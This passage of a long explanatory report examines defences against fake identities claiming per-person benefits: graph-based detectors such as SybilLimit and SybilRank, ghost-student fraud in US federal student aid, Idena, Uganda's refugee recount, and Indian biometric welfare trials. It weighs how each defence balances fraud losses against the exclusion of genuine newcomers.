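4. If the two routes cross at a member who has recorded the suspect's key, the verifier accepts the suspect.

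Two honest routes usually cross, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. If each route passed through 2,000 members drawn at random from a million, they would share four members on average and have a 98% chance of sharing at least one.

A fake's route can reach the honest members only through an attack edge. The fixed rules then send every route that crosses the same attack edge along the same path, and the routes differ only in how many steps they have left. The number of distinct routes through one attack edge is therefore smaller than the number of steps in a route, and each route can register only one key. In a simulated network of a million members, routes had 1,906 steps, so about 1,900 fakes could get in through each attack edge. With about 500 attack edges, the accepted fakes would outnumber the honest members.

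*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this to about 10 fakes per attack edge. Each member sends thousands of routes of 10 to 15 steps, and only the last link of each route counts as a possible meeting point. Short routes are less likely to stray among the fakes, and they give the attacker fewer paths into the honest network. Some of the verifier's routes will stray anyway, and the attacker could use them to get any number of fakes accepted. SybilLimit therefore caps how many suspects each route can admit, at roughly four times the average for the verifier's routes. An attacker would need about 100,000 attack edges to outnumber a million honest members.

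Yu and colleagues prove that any test based on how quickly random walks spread through a network must accept at least a few fakes for each link between a fake and an honest person (an "attack edge"), because a few fakes attached to one honest person look the same as that person's relatives. These methods can stop someone from registering 10,000 false households, but someone who wants three extra food parcels may need to persuade only one honest person to link to the fakes.

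### How SybilRank scores accounts

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, designed for a company that can see its whole network. SybilRank ranks all accounts instead of accepting or rejecting each one.

1. Staff check some accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among the genuine ones, called seeds.
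2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends.
3. The process stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts.
4. The program divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

If the rounds continued long enough, every account would end up with the same score. Stopping early leaves most of the trust among the honest accounts, because little of it has had time to pass through the attack edges.

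Suppose A, B, C and D are genuine users who are all friends with one another. N is a genuine newcomer whose only friend is A. X, Y and Z are fake accounts that have befriended one another, and D has accepted a friend request from X. Staff start by splitting 432 units of trust equally between B and C. There are eight accounts, so the number of rounds is log₂ 8 = 3.

| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Score |
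|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 121 | 30.3 |
| B | 3 | 216 | 72 | 96 | 74 | 24.7 |
| C | 3 | 216 | 72 | 96 | 74 | 24.7 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 97 | 24.3 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 21 | 21.0 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

In the first round, B and C each send 72 units of trust to each of their three friends. A is a friend of both, so it receives 144. After three rounds, N and X hold the same amount of trust, but N has one friend and X has three, so N scores three times as high. Having few friends therefore doesn't by itself put a newcomer among the fakes.

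Suppose N were replaced by three genuine newcomers who know one another, perhaps a refugee family, and only one of them knew A. Their links to A would match the fakes' links to D exactly, so they would also score 7, 6 and 6. No calculation based only on these links and seeds could tell the two groups apart. Someone would have to check one of the newcomers and make that person a seed.

Cao and colleagues do something similar on a large scale. They use a standard algorithm to divide the network into communities, and staff then look for seeds in each major community. In simulations with one central community and four loosely attached ones, SybilRank was more accurate when the seeds were spread across all five than when they were all in the central one.

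### The deployment at Tuenti

Tuenti was the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million accounts. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on an August 2011 copy of its friendship network and found 595 communities, 25 of them with more than 100,000 members. Staff inspected only about 100 accounts as possible seeds, or four for each of the 25 largest communities, so most of the small communities presumably had none inspected.

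The researchers then checked the bottom of the ranking by hand. The lowest 2,000 accounts were all fake. Higher up, they inspected a random 100 from every 50,000 accounts. Essentially all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

By comparison, about 5% of the accounts that users reported to Tuenti were fake. Cao and colleagues estimate that staff would need 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes by reviewing the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and about 10,300 hours to find as many through user reports.

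These figures measure how many of the flagged accounts were fake, but not how many fakes SybilRank missed, because Tuenti kept the necessary numbers confidential. Before running SybilRank, the researchers set aside very recent accounts, because genuine newcomers have weak connections and would have caused false alarms. They also left out about 75,000 accounts with no path of friendships to the main network. A helper can therefore learn almost nothing from the 90% figure about how SybilRank would treat people who have just arrived.

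Boshmaf (2016) describes a later system, Íntegro, which was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti deployed it. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. This may hurt some genuine newcomers, because their first friends are likely to include people who accept every request.

### Fakes with real friends

Tuenti let people join only by invitation, which probably helped SybilRank. Every fake therefore began with a link to its inviter, and many of the fakes that SybilRank found were linked to one another.

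In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014), Yang, Wilson and colleagues worked with a researcher from Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, to study its fake accounts. Cao and colleagues, who discuss earlier results from this work, report that a sample of 660,000 fakes did not form tight-knit communities, and that 70% of the fakes detected had no links to other fakes. Renren had found fakes by their behaviour, so fakes that behaved more like ordinary users could have had different connections.

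Cao and colleagues reply that SybilRank needs fakes to have few links to real users, but doesn't need them to cluster. But if a fake's friends are all real users, every one of its links is an attack edge. In the worked example, N would still score 21 if it were a fake whose request A had accepted.

SybilRank's accuracy falls quickly as fake accounts befriend more genuine users. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 friendships between fakes and genuine users, or fewer than one for every three fakes, SybilRank ranked a randomly chosen genuine user above a randomly chosen fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

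Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank to detect large numbers of cheap fake accounts, which they assumed could not befriend many real people. Language models weaken this assumption because an attacker can use one to keep up friendly conversations with many strangers at little cost. Such accounts may also be hard to detect by their behaviour. Cao and colleagues report that even in 2011, Facebook's automated defences caught only 20% of the fakes one research team deployed, and users had flagged almost all of the ones caught.

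### Finding communities instead of fakes

Viswanath, Post and colleagues compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010). They found that all four rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted account. All four put members of the trusted account's community first, but their rankings otherwise had little in common. A community-finding algorithm not designed for Sybil attacks detected fake accounts about as well.

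To test how this affects honest people in other communities, Viswanath and colleagues built a network of 512 honest members in two halves. They gradually replaced links between the halves with links inside them, without changing anyone's number of friends, until only five links joined the halves. At each stage they attached 256 fakes by 40 randomly placed links and measured how well the methods ranked honest members above fakes. As the halves separated, accuracy fell almost to chance. By the end, the trusted account's half had about 20 links to the fakes and only five to the other honest half, so the methods could be expected to confuse that other half with the fakes.

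The same problem appeared in eight real networks, including Facebook friendships, emails and scientific co-authorship. The methods were less accurate in networks that divided more strongly into communities, with a correlation of −0.81. SybilRank reduces this problem by spreading seeds across communities, but this only helps communities large enough for somebody to notice and check, which might exclude a few refugee families who arrived last month.

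### Removing people with few links before a test

Yu and colleagues removed every account with fewer than five links before they tested SybilLimit. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, point out that the test also measured only how many fakes SybilLimit accepted, not how many honest members it rejected.

Mohaisen and colleagues applied the same kind of trimming to DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which co-authors count as linked. The network shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, so a five-link minimum would exclude about three quarters of them. A network of friendships would probably lose a smaller share, because most researchers have more friends than co-authors. But people who need help may well have fewer links than average, especially if they have just moved or rarely leave home.

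Mohaisen and colleagues also measured how many steps a random walk needs before its position no longer depends much on where it started. SybilLimit's tests had used 10 or 15 steps. From the worst starting points, walks needed at least 100 to 400 steps in the DBLP, YouTube and Facebook networks, and 1,500 to 2,500 in LiveJournal, a blogging site. Walks from most starting points needed fewer, but usually still more than 15. When the researchers ran SybilLimit without an attacker, a verifier in some networks accepted almost all the honest members only when routes were much longer than earlier work had assumed.

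Longer routes reach more isolated people, but they also let in more fakes. The number of fakes accepted per attack edge is roughly proportional to route length, so making routes ten times as long to include a network's most isolated members would likely let in about ten times as many fakes.

*Keep your friends close* suggests that a helper who counts only strong relationships, to keep fakes out, would exclude more honest people. The paper finds that accepting all honest members takes much longer walks in high-trust networks, such as co-authorship networks, than in online social networks, because the high-trust networks divide into tighter communities.

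### Judging new accounts by their friend requests

*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, Facebook's method for the recent accounts that Cao and colleagues set aside. SybilEdge uses data on whom a new user sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Some people are more popular targets for fakes than for real users, and some are better than others at rejecting fakes. A refusal from someone who usually accepts real users and rejects fakes is therefore more informative than one from someone who rejects everyone.

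After a few friend requests, SybilEdge ranked a random real user above a random fake more than 90% of the time. This is a strong result for such new accounts, but it could still mean many false alarms. For example, a test that ranks this well might catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of real users. If 50 of 1,000 new accounts were fake, it would flag 45 fakes and 95 real users.

SybilEdge also depends on data about many earlier friend requests to the same people. A food bank has no similar data unless its applicants ask existing members to vouch for them.

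### Whether to refuse people or check them

Cao and colleagues intended SybilRank to help staff decide which accounts to inspect first and which users should have to solve a puzzle that is hard for software, not to suspend accounts automatically. If Tuenti had suspended the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts without inspecting them, it would have removed about 20,000 genuine ones. The researchers estimate that inspecting an account takes about ten seconds, so there is little reason to skip inspection.

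A charity's checks would usually take longer, and a wrong refusal could leave someone without a meal or a bed instead of an account. But the charity could still use a ranking to decide whom its staff should check. It could serve well-connected applicants immediately and give the others a first parcel while they wait to be checked. The second check should use a different kind of evidence. A refugee with few local friends may also have no papers, so asking for a passport could exclude the same person twice, whereas a caseworker could meet the family. The charity would still have to assess need separately.

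A helper could also limit what a suspicious group receives without deciding who is fake. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012) call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection. SumUp, one of the methods in the 2010 comparison, applies it to online voting by limiting how many votes can pass through each link. A food bank could similarly allow one parcel a week through each link between a group and the people the food bank already trusts. In the worked example, X, Y and Z would get one parcel between them instead of three. The family of three newcomers would also have to share one parcel, because only one of them knows A.

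## Records of programmes that pay per person

Since the pandemic, American community colleges have received huge numbers of applications from "ghost students", fake students whose controllers want government aid. Federal student aid works much like a per-recipient rule because it pays each eligible student separately. A college that admits nearly everyone usually can't judge a new applicant by their friends.

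### Why false enrolments pay

Students apply for federal loans and Pell Grants through the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). Pell Grants go to students with low incomes and don't have to be repaid. The college takes its tuition out of the aid and passes the rest to the student for living costs. According to The Week's *‘Ghost students’ are stealing millions in student aid*, fraudsters target community colleges because their low tuition leaves more of the aid to collect.

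The features that make this fraud easy exist for good reasons. Open admission gives a chance to people with poor or missing school records, online classes suit people with jobs or children, and need-based grants go to people who couldn't otherwise afford to study. But together they let a stranger with no history and no visible income get money from a college without meeting any of its staff. Jason Williams, an official in the Education Department's inspector general's office, says in WTOP's *Inside the ‘ghost student’ scam that uses identity theft* that people have tried to steal student aid for decades, but that the pandemic move to online learning "really did open the door".

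A ghost student has to look active until the money arrives. Victor DeVore, a dean in the San Diego Community College District, says in 10News' *Almost half of the San Diego Community College District's 2025 applicants* that they typically take part in the first few weeks of an online class and stop after the first payment. AI reduces the labour of doing this for hundreds of students. Prosecutors quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Operation Ghostbusters targets student aid fraud built on stolen identities* say that scammers used AI to fill in applications, complete coursework and make a student appear present in an online classroom. One defendant allegedly collected more than $1 million linked to over 300 student accounts.

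People still do some of the work of detecting fake students. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) describes a suspected ghost student who joined a video call with staff in San Diego and held up a valid-looking ID that matched the face on the screen. The staff noticed that the same student seemed to log in from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next.

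### Stolen, invented and borrowed identities

An entirely invented student should fail an early check. Aaron Lemon-Strauss, who runs the FAFSA programme, said on NASFAA's *OTC Inside the Beltway*, a podcast for college financial aid staff, that the government compares every new account with Social Security records to confirm that the person exists and is alive. A stolen identity passes because the person exists. Fraudsters also use identities that mix stolen details with invented ones, which MundoNow's *Treasury Detects $270 Million in Suspicious Student Aid Fraud* (2026) calls synthetic identities.

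In a third scheme, the fraudster pays real people to enrol and collects aid in their names. The Treasury calls these people "straw students" (Athrappully, 2026, *$270 Million In Suspicious Student Aid Fraud Flagged By Treasury*). A live identity check can catch someone using a stolen name, but a straw student can pass it under their own name and then hand over the money.

A Sybil attack can use real people's names, even when each belongs to a different living person. Brandon Robinson of Detroit pleaded guilty in 2026 to a scheme that ran from January 2015 to February 2024. He submitted false aid claims for more than 1,200 people at over 100 colleges, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, in *Detroiter Pleads Guilty in $16M Federal Student Aid Fraud Scheme*. Of the $16 million awarded, the colleges paid out a little over $10 million, or around $8,000 per person.

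The court records describe straw students, who are usually real people, although the prosecutor called them "more than 1,000 fake students". Robinson also admitted aggravated identity theft, so at least some of the names were presumably stolen. Athrappully reports that a court later sentenced a Detroit man to 92 months in prison for this scheme and others. The fraud went on for nine years, mostly before AI could write convincing coursework.

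### What the figures count

The San Diego district received 49,674 fraudulent applications in 2025, 43% of its total. It paid scammers about $1.07 million and stopped another $9.25 million by detecting the fraud first. Roughly a tenth of the money at stake got through, or about $21 for each fraudulent application. The 43% is a share of applications, not of the district's students or aid, and one person may have sent thousands of applications.

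California's community colleges also receive many fraudulent applications but lose little aid to them. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports that the colleges identified 31.4% of applications as fraudulent in 2024. Biometric Update's *Stop ghost students stealing college financial aid with biometric liveness* cites Associated Press data showing over 1.2 million fraudulent applications, at least 223,000 suspected false enrolments and more than $11 million lost that year. Fewer than one in five fraudulent applications led to an enrolment. CalMatters reports that even in the worst months, scammers received less than 1% of the aid paid to the colleges' students.

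California considered charging applicants up to $10, but dropped the idea when fraud declined. The 2024 figures give a rough idea of what such a fee would have done. Fraudsters took about $9 per fraudulent application, so a $10 fee would have wiped out their average gain, though they could have sent only the applications most likely to succeed. If the 1.2 million fraudulent applications were 31.4% of the total, there were about 2.6 million genuine ones. Genuine applicants would have paid about $26 million in fees, more than twice what the fraudsters stole.

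In October 2026, the Justice Department announced that investigators had identified 830,840 potentially fraudulent student aid IDs, the accounts people use to apply for aid. The investigators recommended disabling the IDs, which were linked to nearly $130 million in aid. IBTimes UK's *'Ghost Student' Fraudsters Use AI and Stolen IDs* cautions that this doesn't establish that every ID was fraudulent or that anyone stole the full amount. Three weeks later, an FBI official gave nearly the same numbers without the "potentially", saying that 830,000 fraudulent accounts had been used to steal more than $130 million (ABC News, *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud*, 2026).

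The average is about $156 per ID, far less than a typical grant or loan, so most of these IDs probably never received any money. The Justice Department also reported that the FBI had identified more than $32 million in losses from similar schemes, that the charges against the first five defendants covered $2.92 million in intended losses, and that total fraud was well over $200 million. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the money more than once.

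### The "$1 billion prevented"

In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced that it had prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud since January. The announcement gives no method for calculating this figure. In April 2026, the department's *Victories for American Taxpayers* (2026) broke the total down for ten states and credited the department with preventing $171 million of fraud in California, again without giving a method.

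Officials in California didn't recognise the department's figure of $171 million. Jory Hadsell, of the state chancellor's office, told CalMatters that the federal policy had made no difference because most colleges were already doing the required checks. Kiran Kodithala, whose company sells fraud-detection software to the colleges, estimated that the software had prevented about $34 million in fraud since the previous summer, and he saw no basis for the department's figure. Not every college used his software, and he has an interest in promoting it. But the department's figure is about 30 times the $5.6 million in federal aid that the colleges reported losing in the worst quarter on record.

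The US Department of Education seems to calculate prevented fraud by adding up the aid attached to applications that it flags or rejects. By July 2026, it was reporting a total of $2 billion. CC Daily's *ED's efforts prevent $2B in student aid fraud* (2026) explains that this total includes aid for applicants whom colleges would have caught themselves before paying. It also reports that the newest screening system had rejected more than 53,000 applications worth $212 million, or about $4,000 each.

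If so, the total doesn't measure how much extra money the policy saved. San Diego stopped $9.25 million in 2025 through its own detection. If the federal system had rejected those applications first, the department could have counted all $9.25 million as fraud it had prevented, even though the scammers would have received no less than before. This method would also count mistakes as savings. If the system wrongly rejects a genuine student who was due $4,000, and she gives up, the total for fraud prevented rises by $4,000.

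The department has also changed how it describes one of its totals. It first reported nearly $90 million in payments to ineligible recipients. About $10 million of this was improper loan payments made before the department restored a check on students' records, and such payments can happen without any false identity. In December, it described the same $90 million as fraud and said that over $40 million of it had gone to companies using bots disguised as students. In the earlier announcement, it had said that a similar sum went to ineligible individuals and hadn't mentioned bots.

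### From checking some applicants to screening all of them

In June 2025, Federal Student Aid's *Significant Actions to Prevent Fraud through Identity Verification* (2025) required colleges, as a first step, to verify the identity of additional first-time applicants that summer. Inside Higher Ed reported that the Department of Education expected this to affect about 125,000 students, who would have to show their college a valid government photo ID in person or on a video call.

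In August, the department flagged about 300,000 more applications. Carrasco's *ED Provides Update on Identity Verification Reporting Functionality in FAFSA Partner Portal* reported that, until then, colleges could not send the results of identity checks back through the new portal. The department therefore did not routinely learn through that system which flagged applicants were genuine. In a comment below the article, a financial aid officer whose term started the following Monday described that day as one of the most overwhelming in 15 years.

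Since 26 April 2026, the department has screened every application. A machine-learning model assesses the applicant's answers and behaviour while they fill in the form. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out four levels of risk:

| Risk level | What the applicant has to do | What the college receives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing extra | An ordinary application |
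| Moderate | Nothing extra | A valid application with a warning |
| High | Show a government ID and their face on camera | A valid application if the check succeeds, otherwise a rejected one |
| Highest | No online check available | A rejected application |

The camera check works only on a phone or tablet, which applicants can borrow. They have a short time to fetch their ID and can't pause the check. The system accepts a driving licence, passport, tribal card or permanent resident card, but not a school ID. If it rejects an application, the applicant can still ask their college to check their identity in person or by video.

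The department also ran its model on forms submitted before the launch and selected about 300,000 of them for colleges to check. These were separate from the 300,000 of the previous August. In June, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require identity screening, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

### Students who lost their places

Much of the harm to genuine students comes from lost places rather than lost money. Beatriz Chaidez, who heads a college district in San Jose, described an online class whose 50 places filled within minutes, with another 100 people on the waiting list. WTOP reports that only six of these students were real. Delaware County Community College in Pennsylvania found more than 500 fake students in its classes in 2023, and an administrator there said they had taken seats from legitimate students.

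A class has a fixed number of seats, so a false student can exclude a real one even if staff discover the fraud before paying any aid. The damage is therefore greater than the amount stolen. If staff remove the false students after term begins, it may be too late for someone who needed that class to graduate and has already made other plans.

Identity theft can harm a newcomer more directly. When Murat Mayor and his son, a high-school senior, tried to apply for aid, they found that accounts already existed in both their names, with applications to several community colleges. It took them months to clear their names from the enrolment records. The son was a newcomer, but the system already held a history that someone else had created in his name.

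### Students caught by the checks

The US Department of Education expects very few genuine students to have trouble with its screening. Its best evidence is that only 0.4% of the students flagged since a new screening partnership began in autumn 2025 were legitimate students who took the extra steps to verify their identity, according to CC Daily's *ED's plan to weed out fake student aid applications* (2026).

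The low reported figure is reassuring only if nearly all genuine students took the steps to prove their identity. Suppose the system flags 1,000 applications and four people prove who they are, so the reported figure is 0.4%. The other 996 applications may all be fraudulent. But if 40 of the 1,000 were genuine and 36 of those applicants gave up, the figure would be the same. To tell these cases apart, the department would have to contact a random sample of those who never responded and find out who they were.

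The new system makes some of these losses even harder to see. Lemon-Strauss confirmed that if an applicant closes the form when the camera check appears, the department receives no application and records no rejection. Applicants who decline the check but submit the form appear as rejected. But aid administrators point out in Inside Higher Ed's *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool* (2026) that a college can't tell whether a rejected application came from a fraudster or an eligible student who couldn't finish the check.

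A genuine student who is flagged has to contact the college, which has mixed incentives. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) requires the college to help anyone it has enrolled or admitted, but not other flagged people. If the college pays someone who turns out to be a fraud, it must return the money, even if it had no warning. It faces no comparable charge for refusing a genuine student. Lemon-Strauss added that the department would look into colleges that clear flagged students unusually often, though he allowed that there might be a good reason, such as a group the model had failed to take into account. A college that serves many refugees could still reasonably worry about standing out.

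Some groups will find the check harder than others. Prisoners can receive aid and aren't exempt from screening, but many have no phone, so they may have to go through the college if they are rejected. California's own plan to verify every applicant ran late, partly because the identities of students under 18 were difficult to confirm. By May 2026, almost a year after the colleges' governing board voted to require verification, only about half of the state's college students were verifying their identity.

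*FAFSA Fraud Checks Hit Low-Income Students the Hardest*, published by GradPilot, a commercial site for college applicants, cites survey research on driving licences. In households with incomes under $30,000, 39% of adults had no licence showing their current name and address, compared with about 9% in households above $100,000. This overstates the problem for student aid, because some of those adults have another accepted ID. The article also cites research finding that about a quarter of students selected for older FAFSA checks never finished them and lost their aid. Those checks mostly concerned income, so the figure can't be applied directly to a camera check. Still, it is a reason not to assume that everyone who drops out of verification is a fraudster.

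### Fraud that nobody reports

Fraud figures include only detected fraud, and some thefts are detected later, when a victim complains. DeVore says that people usually discover a loan in their name two or three years afterwards, when they look at their credit report. A stolen grant is harder to notice because it creates no debt and doesn't appear on the report. A straw student who was paid to take part has no reason to complain. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent stolen loans and underrepresent paid accomplices.

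This also makes success rates hard to interpret. The owner of one detection product told ABC News that it immediately catches around 95% of fake applications. To calculate that rate, he would need to know how many fakes his software and the colleges both missed. He could plant test applications and count how many got through, but real fraudsters may be better at avoiding detection than his testers.

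Falling fraud figures are ambiguous too. In the Los Rios district around Sacramento, staff suspected fraud in 64% of applications in early 2025 and about 12% a year later. The district credits better filtering, including by the state before applications reach the district. That is plausible, especially since California's reported losses fell over the same period, but both numbers would also have fallen if fraudsters had learned to avoid detection.

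### When every account belongs to a real person

Idena, a cryptocurrency network, tried to pay each person once without asking for documents. Participants had to solve puzzles that were easy for people but hard for software. Everyone took the test at the same time, so that nobody could take it for several accounts in turn, and each account that passed could earn rewards. The method resembles an online version of Ford and Strauss's pseudonym parties.

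*Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, found that organisers on the network controlled many real people's accounts. The test ensured, as its designers intended, that there was a different person behind each account, but it couldn't establish who controlled the account afterwards or who kept the money.

Suppose an account earns $10 and an organiser pays its owner $4 to take the test and hand over control. With 100 such accounts, the organiser makes $600. A check for fake people would find none, because each account belongs to a different human, even though one party controls all 100 shares. The deal appeals most to people for whom $4 is a lot of money, so a payment meant to be equal ends up paying the poorest participants least. But unlike invented identities, these are real people who receive some of the money, and they would lose it if their accounts were closed.

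Idena's organisers and Robinson's straw students both exploited the fact that proving each identity belongs to a separate human doesn't prove that each human acts for themselves. People could likewise rent out their credentials to the operators of AI agents.

### A recount of refugees in Uganda

Sometimes a helper can check a whole register at once. In 2018, Uganda's government and the UN refugee agency asked refugees to have their biometric data recorded, and the official number of refugees fell from about 1.4 million to about 1.1 million. Aid agencies had been using the higher number to plan food and other help.

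Some of the missing 300,000 may well have been duplicates and invented names, which a fingerprint or iris scan is good at removing. But refugees who had gone home, moved to another country or died would also have disappeared from the total, as would those who were too ill to travel to the recount or never heard about it. The difference between the two totals doesn't show how many of the 300,000 fall into each group.

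The number of false claims could also have exceeded 300,000, because a Ugandan who posed as a refugee and attended in person would have supplied a unique set of fingerprints and stayed on the list.

The agencies could have separated the cases by taking a random sample of the names that dropped off and sending people to look for them. This would still have missed people who never registered, perhaps because they feared what the authorities would do with their fingerprints. They would have been absent from both totals, just as students who hear about the camera check and never open the form are absent from the FAFSA records. Measuring this loss requires a comparison with similar people who faced no check, which randomised field experiments can provide.

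## Field experiments on identity checks

When a government or lender introduces a check in some randomly chosen places before others, researchers can compare the people who face it with similar people who don't. They have done this with fingerprint checks in India and Malawi, and with in-person applications in Indonesia.

### Finding duplicates and confirming claimants

A biometric check can be either deduplication or authentication. Deduplication compares each new enrolment with everyone already on the register to find people who have enrolled twice. Authentication compares the claimant, at each payment, only with the record of the person she says she is.

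Suppose Amina has enrolled once as Amina and once as Fatima. Authentication won't catch her, because her fingerprint matches both records, but deduplication should. If she has enrolled only once and an official is secretly collecting her wages, deduplication will find nothing wrong with the register. Authentication will stop the official, who can't supply her fingerprint.

Only deduplication directly targets Sybil identities. Authentication can stop someone who uses other people's names without their cooperation, but not someone who pays them to take part, as with straw students.

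The two procedures also fail in different ways. A register of a million people contains about 500 billion pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, it would flag 500 pairs as the same person. Genuine newcomers would be especially exposed, because they would be flagged when they enrol. Authentication makes far fewer comparisons, but a genuine recipient has to pass every time. If the scanner failed at random 2% of the time and nobody could retry, about one recipient in five would be turned away at least once in a year of monthly payments. In practice, the failures would mostly affect the same people, such as labourers with worn fingerprints.

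### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced fingerprint Smartcards for two programmes. One guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays small monthly pensions, mainly to poor people who are old, widowed or disabled. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) describe how they and the state randomly chose which areas would get the cards first. The study covered 157 subdistricts in a region of about 19 million people. The state introduced the cards in 112 of them and made the other 45 wait about two years.

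To collect a payment, a worker put the card into a portable device. The device selected one of ten fingers at random, compared its scan with the record on the card, and printed a receipt.

The researchers surveyed about 8,100 households and measured leakage as the gap between what the state recorded as paid and what people said they had received. They estimated leakage in the jobs programme at 30.7% in the waiting areas and 18% in the Smartcard areas. Official spending was about the same in both, but households in the Smartcard areas earned 24% more from the programme. Pension leakage was much lower to begin with, and it also fell by almost half.

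The 30.7% and 18% are less certain than the rise in earnings. Official records list payments by job card, and the researchers estimated that households with job cards had 1.9 of them on average, so they had to scale up the official payments before comparing them with what households received. A difference this large between the two percentages would also arise by chance about 11% of the time if the cards being tested had no effect.

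Muralidharan and colleagues also looked at how officials were taking the money from the jobs programme:

| Form of leakage | Waiting areas | Change with Smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| Household doesn't exist or has moved away for good | 11% of households | No clear change |
| Real household, but officials recorded payments it never got | 26% of job cards with recorded payments | Down 8.4 percentage points |
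| Worker had to pay a bribe to collect wages | About 2% of workers | No clear change |

Almost all the measurable improvement came from the second row. An official who claims wages in the names of several real people and keeps the money is running a kind of Sybil attack, because the state believes it is paying separate workers. Authentication made this harder by requiring those workers to scan their fingerprints.

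The trial had little effect on invented households, and Muralidharan and colleagues report no count of people who had enrolled twice. The figure of 1.9 job cards per household could indicate double enrolment, because a household with two cards might get more than its 100 days. But the figure is an average from two sets of official statistics, and extra cards may have innocent explanations. The device couldn't have shown whether people had enrolled twice, because a worker with two Smartcards would match both.

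### What protected people without cards

The new system didn't make it harder to get work or a pension. The share of households that worked in the jobs programme during the study period was 7 percentage points higher than the 42% in the waiting areas. Officials had a fixed budget to spend and fewer names to misuse, so they apparently gave more people real work. Workers also spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment, which had taken nearly two hours including travel.

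After two years, only about half of all payments in the Smartcard areas went to people with cards. The state kept paying everyone else by hand against a paper list. This protected people who had no card but also let payments to ghost beneficiaries continue.

Ending manual payments would probably have cut leakage much further. As genuine workers enrol, ghosts make up a growing share of the names without a card. But the genuine workers still without one are likely to be those who find enrolment hardest, so a helper who stops manual payments to catch the ghosts will also cut off these people.

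Muralidharan and colleagues found no group that the cards had clearly harmed. When they ranked households by the amount received, those in the Smartcard areas did at least as well at every rank as those in the waiting areas. Some households may still have lost out, because larger gains for others could hide a few losses. At least 90% of recipients who had a card or had enrolled for one preferred the new system, although most worried about losing the card or finding the reader broken.

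### Food rations in Jharkhand

The same economists got a much less favourable result in Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, where households buy subsidised grain from local ration shops. The state began to require a fingerprint match with Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID, before shops handed over grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combines a randomised trial of this requirement, in an area with about 15 million recipients, with a study of later reforms that the state did not randomise.

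In the randomised trial, authentication alone did not reduce leakage. It raised the average household's cost of collecting rations by about 17%, counting the time and money spent on trips to the shop. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

Leakage fell only when the state began using the electronic records to decide how much grain to send. If the records showed that a shop should still have grain, the state deducted that amount from the next delivery. Many shopkeepers no longer had the grain, so they had less to hand out, and their customers bore part of the loss. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

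Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghost beneficiaries". The Wire reports that the researchers surveyed a sample of the cards cancelled between 2016 and 2018 and found that close to 88% belonged to genuine households, so at most about 12% could have belonged to invented ones. Some genuine households may have held a second card, so the survey doesn't give an exact number of duplicates. But a state that counted every cancelled card as a ghost would overstate the number of invented households it had removed at least eightfold, much as American officials may have overstated the fraud they prevented by counting every rejected student.

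### Why the two Indian results differ

The most important difference is probably that Andhra Pradesh manually paid people who couldn't authenticate, while Jharkhand required authentication to get food.

The two states also had different kinds of theft. In Andhra Pradesh, officials were claiming wages in the names of people who knew nothing about it, which fingerprint checks can prevent. A ration shopkeeper can scan a customer's finger and then give her less grain than he records, and authentication does not detect this because it verifies only her identity.

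Along with changing the ID check, Andhra Pradesh moved payments from distant post offices into the villages and hired local women to make them. Within the Smartcard areas, payments became quicker in villages that had switched to the new system, even for people without cards, but leakage fell only among people who had them. This suggests that the new payment staff, rather than the fingerprints, saved people time, though it is only weak evidence because the researchers didn't assign cards at random within these areas. In Jharkhand, people went to the same shops as before but had to complete an extra step that could fail.

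Andhra Pradesh spent as much as before, so workers received more pay as theft fell, while Jharkhand saved money by sending less grain.

Timing and administrative skill probably also helped. Andhra Pradesh started its project in 2006 and had solved the main practical problems in other districts before the trial began in 2010. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* cautions that the state was better run than many others and put a lot of political effort into the cards.

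### The dispute over biometric welfare

Critics of biometric welfare, including the economist Jean Drèze, accept the evidence of exclusion in Jharkhand but dispute how Muralidharan and colleagues presented the benefits. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the critics argue that public summaries of the study repeatedly implied it had experimental evidence that leakage fell after authentication was introduced, when it had none. The researchers have defended their interpretation.

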